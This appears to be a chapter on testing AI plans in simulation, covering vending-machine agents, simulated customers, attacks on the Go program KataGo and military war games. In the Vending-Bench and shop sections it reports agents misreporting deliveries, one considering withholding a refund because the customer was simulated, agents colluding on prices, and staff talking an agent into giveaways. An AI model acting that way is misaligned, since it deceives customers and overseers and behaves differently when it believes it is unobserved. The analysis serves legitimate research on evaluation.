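The simulators described so far predict what happens to blocks, robots, games and software. Many plans also depend on what other people will do, so rehearsing those plans requires a simulator of people. When nobody knows how those people will behave, a planner could test the plan against many different versions of them, as domain randomisation does with physical properties such as friction. Whether this works as well for people depends on how simulated people differ from real ones.

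### One business, simulated and real

A small shop run by a language model allows an unusually direct comparison between simulation and reality. Backlund and Petersson (2025), two founders of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, first built a simulated version called *Vending-Bench*. It gave language models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The models had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails, using facts about real wholesalers from the web.

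The simulator calculated customers' purchases with an equation, using values that GPT-4o guessed without sales records. For each product, these were a normal price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If a drink normally costs $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, a price of $2.50 is 25% above normal and cuts sales by 37.5%. The simulator then adjusted sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and added random noise.

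Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and a person who made one attempt finished with $844. Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money.

The loss alone does not contradict the simulation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its money in only three of the five simulated runs. But the causes were different. In the shortest simulated run, the agent treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, and it eventually stopped running the business. In the real shop, much of the trouble came from customers, who could send the agent messages.

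An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others made similar requests. The agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, used those codes to renegotiate prices it had already quoted, and got some items free. One offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent did not accept. None of this could happen in Vending-Bench, where customers could only buy at the posted price or not buy at all.

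A short trial with no real stock would probably have revealed the haggling. Anthropic's employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so an afternoon of messages from a dozen of them might have been enough.

### Later shops, and customers who changed tactics

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of more businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office machines with more than 500 users. A second report from Anthropic, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), follows the original shop and its new branches in New York and London. In 2026 Google's Gemini began running a café in Stockholm, and Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports its early finances. The only available figure for a San Francisco store run by Claude comes from the consultancy McMillanDoolittle, which cites Bloomberg. Vending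 Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives results from a newer version of the simulation, in which machines compete.

| Business | Customers | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, 2025 | Simulated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $500 became $2,218 on average |
| Anthropic's office shop, first month | Real | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Seven office machines, to August 2025 | Real | Six models | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
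| Anthropic's shops, later in 2025 | Real | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks |
| Competing machines, 2026 | Simulated | Claude Opus 5 | Average balance of $11,182 after a simulated year |
| Stockholm café, first weeks, 2026 | Real | Gemini | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent, partly on setup |
| San Francisco store, 2026 | Real | Claude | Lost about $13,000 |

The amounts are not directly comparable because the businesses, models and periods differ. Still, the best agents made money in simulation, while among the real businesses only Anthropic's shops came close to doing so reliably, and only after months of changes. The team switched to newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Most of these changes addressed problems that had come up in the real shop.

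The customers also changed. Anthropic's employees grew tired of haggling and tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agent was ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A trial lasting one afternoon would have shown the haggling but probably not this proposal. Another employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive, and the agent believed it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when the agent moved to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

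Designers can add such lessons to the simulator. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version, informed by the real deployments, that includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Engineers use the same cycle of measuring and correcting for robots, but here each correction covers only something a person has already thought of trying.

Sales records have a similar limit. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes how Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5, which had taken over the Stockholm café, to justify its opening hours. The agent examined past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because it had sold nothing outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. Staying open late for a week would have provided an estimate of evening demand, which no simulation built on those records could have done.

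Petersson also describes combining real and simulated experience by copying a real business with its full history and continuing in simulation. In one case, a listener to a radio station run by Gemini had asked for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. Andon Labs replayed the request in copies of the station, 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs used the copies to measure how often each model would make this mistake, which it could not have learned from one radio station, but the request came from a real listener.

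Copying real history also helps with a problem that robots do not have, which is that an agent may realise its customers are simulated and treat them differently. In one Vending-Bench run, Anthropic's Fable model considered withholding a refund because the customer was not real and could not be hurt. When a simulation starts from a copy of real history, the agent at first has almost no way to tell that it is no longer dealing with the real world.

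### Simulated users tested against people

Many customer-service benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which allows larger and more controlled comparisons. In τ-bench, the customer might want to change a flight or return an order, and the agent has to help without breaking company policy. A program then checks whether the final database is correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks, then had 31 language models play the same roles. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and with some of them the agent's success rate reached 77.8%. The way GPT-4o played the customer suggests why:

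| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. The most common fault the paper reports in simulated users barely affected the agent's score, so a designer who looked only at the score would miss it.

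Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not generally more realistic.

Domain randomisation needs a range of simulators that includes reality. The agent's 63.6% success rate with real people fell within the range from the 31 simulators, because the agent did worse than that with four models specially trained to imitate users. But Zhou and colleagues attribute those low scores to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. A designer who randomised over all 31 simulators would have covered the right success rate with a mixture of customers who were too easy and customers who were confused.

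Adjusting a simulated customer is also harder than adjusting simulated friction. When the team gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on how people had behaved, some of its habits became more human but others became less so, and its index over 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

An average can hide such errors. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each task, so the success rates ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points and averaged 50%. With people in the United States as customers, the agent's success rate averaged 45.2%, which looks close. The researchers then compared the two rates level by level:

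calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* | *hᵢ* − *sᵢ* |.

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated customers, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that level. The error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first difference is probably luck, since an agent may fail five times out of five on a task it can sometimes complete, but there were clearly errors in both directions that partly cancelled out in the average.

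The simulated customer also represented some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age group and dialect or country. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. A planner who had checked the simulator only against speakers of Standard American English would have overestimated its accuracy for the other groups.

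Language models also answer surveys differently from people. Zhou and colleagues asked their human customers to rate the agent after each conversation, and had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Where people differ from friction

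Domain randomisation protects a plan in reality only if the designers know which settings to vary and choose ranges that include the true values. Those values must also stay the same while the plan runs, and they must not depend on the plan.

Some facts about customers meet the first condition. Nobody knew the price elasticity of drinks in Anthropic's office, but it is a number, so an agent trained over a wide range of elasticities would cope with a wrong guess. But varying the elasticity would never make a simulated customer propose an onion contract. In robotics, adding random torques at the joints can cover some errors that no simulator setting reproduces. Conversation has no obvious equivalent, because random messages would mostly be nonsense, while the damaging ones are carefully chosen.

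A fact the designer didn't list may still be on record. The onion law had been public since 1958, and the agent could have found it with a search. An AI that has read widely might therefore list more of the relevant settings than a human designer would, at least for laws and written procedures. A particular office's sense of humor is less likely to be written down.

It is also harder to choose a simulated range that includes what real customers will do. OpenAI's team could be confident that its range included the real weight of a Rubik's Cube. Few designers simulating a snack machine would have included a loss of $49,000 from one customer, but an agent in one of Andon Labs' office machines agreed to a deal of that size. It was running a "happy hour" that offered $50 of store credit for $1, and when a customer asked for a thousand of these, it agreed to give $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

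The values a simulator is fitted to also change over time. Newspaper coverage brought unusual demand to the Stockholm café when it opened, so a simulator fitted to the opening weeks would have been wrong soon afterwards. GPT-5.5 took over later, in quieter conditions. Its results looked better than Gemini's, but Petersson says the situation is too messy to show which model is the better manager.

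People break the last condition most thoroughly. Customers respond to a shop's policy, whereas a floor does not become more slippery because a robot has learned to walk on it quickly. The settings ξ therefore come from a distribution *p*(ξ | π) that changes with the policy π. Improving the policy against past customers can change how later customers behave, as Anthropic found when its employees gave up haggling for other tricks.

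A simulator can include such responses if the simulated people are agents themselves. In the 2026 version of Vending-Bench, rival agents emailed one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The simulator needed no explicit model of broken promises to produce this behavior. But the rivals were all language models, and evidence from τ-bench suggests that language models are poor substitutes for people, particularly impatient or argumentative people.

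### Plans that hold up in many scenarios

Policy analysts have a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty, and it gives the best reason to think that randomisation can extend to institutions. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, does not require anyone to say how likely each future is. It usually works like this:

1. List some candidate plans and the conditions that nobody can predict.
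2. Run every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those conditions.
3. For each combination, calculate each plan's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best plan for that combination.
4. Look for what the combinations with high regret have in common.
5. Revise the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and test it again.

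Suppose a shop makes $1 on each item it sells at full price and loses 50 cents on each discounted item. It sells 60 items a week if it charges everyone full price and 100 if it gives the discount to anyone who asks, but it does not know how many customers will ask once word gets around. Under a third plan, the shop offers the discount but withdraws it after the first week if more than 30% of customers have asked for it. The table shows each plan's profit over ten weeks.

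| Plan | 10% ask | 50% ask | Everyone asks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price only | $600 | $600 | $600 | $250 |
| Discount for anyone who asks | $850 | $250 | −$500 | $1,100 |
| Discount with a review after one week | $850 | $565 | $490 | $110 |

The plan with a review is always close to the best, whether a few customers ask or all of them do. Testing that whole range accounts for customers' reactions without predicting or explaining them. The review also involves a little trial and error, because the shop learns how many people ask by making the offer for a week.

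The same steps would work for a larger problem, such as planning a region's water supply. Analysts at a water agency might find that a plan to rely partly on recycled water and groundwater fails in futures that combine a drier climate, less rain soaking into the ground and deeper cuts in imported water. They could then add a rule to monitor supplies and take further measures if supplies run short, and test the revised plan in the same futures. The method suits this problem because analysts can list the main uncertainties and the agency's plans do not affect rainfall.

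The method protects against wrong values and against reactions that someone thought to include, but it gives no regret figure for a scenario missing from the list. A plan that depends on a warning sign also needs the warning to arrive before the damage is done. The customer who asked for $50,000 of store credit needed only one conversation, so a weekly review would have come too late. A fixed limit on the loss from any single sale would have stopped the deal, even if nobody had imagined the offer.

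## Go programs trained against themselves and beaten by unfamiliar opponents

The rules of Go define every move an opponent might make and exactly how the board will look afterward, so a program that knows them can simulate the board with no model error. The only thing the rules leave open is which move the opponent will choose. Self-play supplies those choices by training the program against copies or earlier versions of itself. Because the board simulator is exact and takes almost no computation to run, self-play in games like Go is the strongest case for rehearsal in simulation.

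Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program named AlphaZero the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games. A separate copy learned each game, starting from random play and repeating these steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result.
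2. A search program uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, choosing moves for both sides, and arrives at better move probabilities.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the real results and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced.

AlphaZero overtook a champion shogi program in less than two hours and the leading chess program, Stockfish, in four. After eight hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaZero played its training games on 5,000 specialised chips. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It had also discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

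### What self-play approaches

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against every possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to play each move a third of the time at random, which guarantees breaking even. The exploitability of a policy π measures how far it falls short of such a strategy:

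exploitability of π = max over π′ of *u*(π′, π) − *V*.

Here *u*(π′, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who uses policy π′, and *V* is the opponent's average payoff if both sides play perfectly. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, so the exploitability is 0.25.

Training a program only against its latest version may never reduce this number. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the right opponent would beat any of them every time. The program can break this cycle by preparing for all of its past play, and its average play then approaches an equal mix of the three moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized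 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) states that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so training covers only a tiny fraction of them. There was still some reason to expect the strongest programs to have few weaknesses. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that loops like the one in rock-paper-scissors become less common as players approach perfect play. It also concludes that training needs a varied population of opponents to get past the loops at lower skill levels.

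Researchers can estimate how exploitable a trained policy is by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a small three-player version, the new opponents earned about 1.0 per round against an agent with 10,000 steps of training and steadily less against later versions, so self-play was making the agent harder to exploit. But in another game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the new opponent eventually won more than half the time against every policy, including those trained against a population.

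### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learned Go by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and in 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

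The first attacker, which cost 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, learned to trick KataGo into passing at a moment when passing lost the game. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The team then repeated the attack on the patched program. This time the attacker learned to win by capturing a large group of stones, at about 14% of the cost of KataGo's training. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

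| Positions KataGo searched before each move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human when it searches 128 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions for one move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is bad at Go, and reached only a novice's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. A human amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, which is the same loop as in rock-paper-scissors.

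The attacker also learned by rehearsal, but it rehearsed with an exact copy of its real opponent, KataGo. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it still used KataGo's network to predict replies, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Even these few wins are remarkable for such a weak player, but the drop suggests that the attack depended heavily on having the right copy, which a planner facing a person or an institution would not have.

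Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, also learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, and then played without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked version of KataGo. He also won after giving the same program a nine-stone head start, an advantage so large that a professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

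### Why KataGo misjudged the positions

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a group that forms a closed loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's network predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and the prediction often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues took five positions from such games and let KataGo search a billion positions from each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

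KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it could naturally count liberties by passing running totals along the connected stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can go round and be added again, so eight liberties might count as sixteen and a doomed group might look safe. In many test positions, the error disappeared when Wu edited the board to break the loop.

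A better counting method would be harder to learn, and self-play rarely penalized the network for lacking one. Wu estimates that large, dangerous loops occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simple method almost always worked against opponents that also had not learned that loops were a weakness.

Later evidence supports the explanation based on rarity more than the one based on neighbouring points. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a Go program built on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of top professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing loops. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning gives a program little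 reason to explore.

Researchers also found a weakness unrelated to loops, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a marker for moves the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. The rule almost never affects who wins, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

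### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions that already contained loops. The resulting versions reliably beat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defended program | Positions searched before each move | New attacker's win rate |
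|---|---|---|
| KataGo with loop training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (gift attack) |
| KataGo with loop training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more loop training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of training won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions. A different attacker with far more training won 42% at the highest setting. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing over the nine rounds as learning to defend against them.

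However, KataGo did not learn to handle other kinds of loop by learning to handle one. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu points out that loops vary in size, in whether the stones inside them can survive, and in how many liberties each group has, and that these features combine into an enormous number of cases. An attacker needs to find only one case that KataGo gets wrong. Human players handle most of the cases with one idea.

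A network that mixes transformer layers with KataGo's usual kind has since done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. A newly trained attacker would be a harder test, since every defence in the table did worse against one.

KataGo is still a strong player in ordinary games. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, as the South Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says he won the second game by keeping the position small and protecting his lead. Shin needed a head start to win, whereas Pelrine, who knew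 about the loops, had beaten KataGo after giving it a much larger one.

Perfect rules therefore do not guarantee that a program has rehearsed what an opponent may do. KataGo could compute the result of every possible move from the rules, but in self-play it practiced only against moves that its own copies chose. Anyone could have exposed the error in seconds by setting up a loop on the board and checking which side KataGo rated as winning, but they would have had to know what to set up, and years of public use had not revealed it.

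### Games in which people have their own conventions

In Go, a strategy that no opponent can exploit would also be safe against people. In cooperative games, a strategy that works well in self-play can still fail with people, because several ways of playing can each work well among players who share them. Two self-driving cars that practise only with each other might settle on driving on the left or on the right, and either would work perfectly in training. On a real road, they would have an even chance of being on the wrong side. If a task depended on ten such arbitrary two-way choices, independent self-play would match all of people's conventions about once in 1,024 attempts.

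People may also refuse an outcome that a calculating player would accept. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Copies of an agent that values only money would learn to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses this game to illustrate a warning from the Meta team that built Cicero, an AI for the board game Diplomacy. The team had argued that self-play without human data may not find a policy that works well with people.

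Diplomacy is a good test because its seven players gain territory through a mixture of teamwork and betrayal. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained an early agent on more than 150,000 human games of a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) then used self-play and no human games. Its agent, DORA, was superhuman in a two-player version, which is zero-sum. In the full game, one DORA agent did no better than average against six agents trained on human games, while one agent trained on human games lost badly against six DORA agents. These results are what one would expect if the two kinds of agent had learned different conventions.

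One remedy is to let an agent practise against itself but penalise it for departing from human play. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a person would choose action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the reward the agent expects from it. With the usual form of the penalty, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose a move 10% of the time and its only alternative 90% of the time, but the rarer move is worth 1 more in self-play. With λ = 1, the agent chooses the rarer move 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.2, 94%. Dreamer 4 had a similar penalty for straying from the Minecraft players it copied. The 2022 paper on human-regularised Diplomacy trained two agents with a method of this kind and entered them in a 200-game tournament with people. Both agents had higher average scores than every human who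 played more than two games.

Cicero, which Meta introduced the same year, played the full game, including the messages between players. It learned from records of human games and conversations, and combined a language model with a planner that predicted what the other players would do. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Self-play alone probably could not have taught it to negotiate with people, because agents that invent their own signals have no reason to make them resemble English.

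The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that involves neither betrayal nor conversation. Players see everyone's cards but their own and can give one another a limited number of hints. Copies of an agent trained together can develop private meanings for the hints, and such agents have done poorly with human partners.

A mismatch of conventions is much easier to detect than KataGo's weakness because it affects ordinary play. A few games with people would expose it, and records of human games would help correct it.

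### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Air combat involves both an opponent's choices and the physical errors that affect robots. In a 2020 simulator contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 developers loaded their agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft.

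In the first flights, the aircraft and the air were real, but the opponents and weapons were still simulated. The agents had no major problems, although their behaviour differed in some ways from the simulator's predictions. Flights against an F-16 flown by a human followed in 2023, and DARPA continued them in 2024. Adding the real opponent later made it easier to tell whether a problem came from the aircraft or from the other pilot's tactics.

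Moving to real flight took a lot of work on the ground. The Air Force had already spent more than a year upgrading the X-62A, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That figure counts software changes, so it doesn't measure how much they retrained the agents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched the aircraft from one set of algorithms to another within minutes and used lessons from earlier tests to improve later ones.

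The agents moved from the simulator to real dogfights in 21 flights, far fewer than they would have needed to learn air combat from real flights alone. Those flights were still a form of trial and error, and the teams could risk mistakes because a specially trained pilot in the back seat could switch off the AI at any moment.

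## War games and the battles that followed

KataGo's self-play never gave it an opponent that thought differently. A war game does, because people play the enemy. Two teams, usually called Blue and Red, command imaginary forces, and umpires decide what happens when those forces meet. A turn typically goes like this:

1. Each team learns what its own scouts, radar and spies would have told it, and no more.
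2. The teams write their orders in separate rooms.
3. The umpires compare the orders and work out which forces meet.
4. They settle each fight with tables, dice, a computer model or their own judgement.
5. They update the map and give each team a new report.

A war game combines two simulators. Umpires use tables to predict physical results, such as how many bombs hit a ship, while the Red team predicts what an enemy would choose to do. Either can be accurate while the other is badly wrong. William McCarty Little, who introduced gaming at the US Naval War College in the 1880s, thought the human opponent mattered most. In *The Art of Conversation*, Brightman and Dewey quote his view that a game's power comes from "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

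### Why practitioners avoid predicting

Peter Perla, who worked for 47 years at the US research organisation CNA, was one of the best-known writers on war gaming. He argued that war gaming is about players and decisions rather than science and mathematics, so it is a different kind of tool from a computer model that analysts run many times with random inputs. People play war games to practise making decisions and to find problems in a plan while there is still time to fix them.

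Predicting the outcome of a war is much harder. A single game follows one path, with one set of players and one run of luck. Designers also leave things out on purpose. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises them to drop details that matter less to the question, to avoid overwhelming the players. Robert Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's war-gaming department, accepts that games can produce valid knowledge, but warns in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that they can also produce "valid-looking garbage".

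A war game is better at exposing a bad plan than at confirming a good one. A plausible enemy move that wrecks the plan is worth knowing about, whatever the dice rolls were. But if only one Red team in ten would think of that move, there is a 90% chance that it won't come up in a single game, and a 12% chance that it won't come up in 20 games with independent Red teams.

Red teams can also make an enemy more competent than it really is. War gamers at RAND compared their earlier games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The games had assumed that Moscow would prepare seriously. In Ukraine, Moscow expected resistance to collapse quickly, and its forces did not follow their own planning principles. Red teams had little reason to plan that poorly. The comparison is loose, though, because Russia might have prepared better for a war with NATO.

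### The American games before the Pacific war

The strongest case for war gaming comes from the Naval War College, where officers played more than 300 games between the world wars, many with Japan as the simulated enemy. They moved model ships across a gridded floor and calculated damage from tables that rated each ship by how many heavy shells it could survive.

Replaying the same war changed the plan for it. In early games the fleet sailed straight for the Philippines and arrived worn down, far from any dock. Later players captured islands along the way and built bases on them, which is roughly what the navy did from 1943. The games also suggested that a carrier should put as many aircraft as possible into the air at once. Starting in 1925, Joseph Reeves, an officer who had studied and taught at the college, tried this on the *Langley*, the first American carrier, and increased the number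 of aircraft it carried from about a dozen to more than 40. The navy also held 21 large exercises at sea between 1923 and 1940, so its officers could compare the results of the games with what worked at sea.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later told the college that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. That was generous, because Japan's long-range torpedo also surprised the Americans badly in 1942 and 1943, and the games had given little attention to submarine attacks on merchant shipping, which became one of the most effective American weapons. The tables were wrong about the torpedo, and more play could not have corrected them because Japan kept its range secret. The games missed the kamikazes because of the other simulator, the players, since no Red team seems to have thought of such attacks.

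### Midway

German officers passed war gaming on to the Japanese in the late 19th century, and Japanese naval leaders partly credited it for their victory over Russia in 1905. According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Japanese games became more deterministic between the wars, and officers began to use lessons from the games as evidence.

From 1 to 4 May 1942, Japan's commanders gathered on the battleship *Yamato* to play out their plan to capture Midway Atoll. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the games. They became notorious for his intervention in a mock attack, which the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes. The American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled two dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the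 hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* still sank, but it returned in a later game about the next campaign. A month later, in the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

Many writers treat this as a warning that the Japanese ignored. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* goes further, stating that the American player did exactly what Nimitz later did and that the umpire ruled the player's actions impossible.

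The museum's curator, Rob Doane, is more cautious. The disputed hits came from bombers based on the island. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the carriers and hit nothing, and dive-bombers sank the carriers. Ugaki's ruling therefore moved the result closer to reality, whatever his motive. If the umpire simply added the two dice, the lowest possible score was two hits, so his rules could not have produced the real result of no hits.

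The story also depends on one witness, the airman Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951. His other claims have not held up well. He wrote, for example, that the Japanese carriers had aircraft on deck and were minutes from launching a strike when the dive-bombers arrived. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) explains how the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used the air groups' own records to disprove this. The carriers had been launching and landing fighters until about ten minutes before the attack, which left no time to bring a strike force up on deck.

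The model was therefore wrong about the bombers, and Ugaki was right to overrule it. If the American player really did place his carriers where Nimitz placed them, the umpire overruled a much better warning, but there is little evidence for that. The Japanese most needed to know where the American carriers were, and they could not learn that from a game. They had planned to send flying boats over Pearl Harbor to check, but found American ships at the reef where the aircraft were to refuel. They cancelled the flight and went ahead with the operation without it.

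### Millennium Challenge 2002

In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) calls this exercise the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, 42 linked computer models and live troops at nine sites. Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ideas about winning wars quickly, in a scenario set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red.

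Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until 2024. Blue had sent an ultimatum with a deadline and moved its fleet into the Gulf, so he decided to strike first. He sent sensitive orders by courier so that Blue could not intercept them. On 26 July he flew a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. Blue's analysts had already concluded that Red was training to hit a major American ship with many missiles at once, but the fleet still was not ready.

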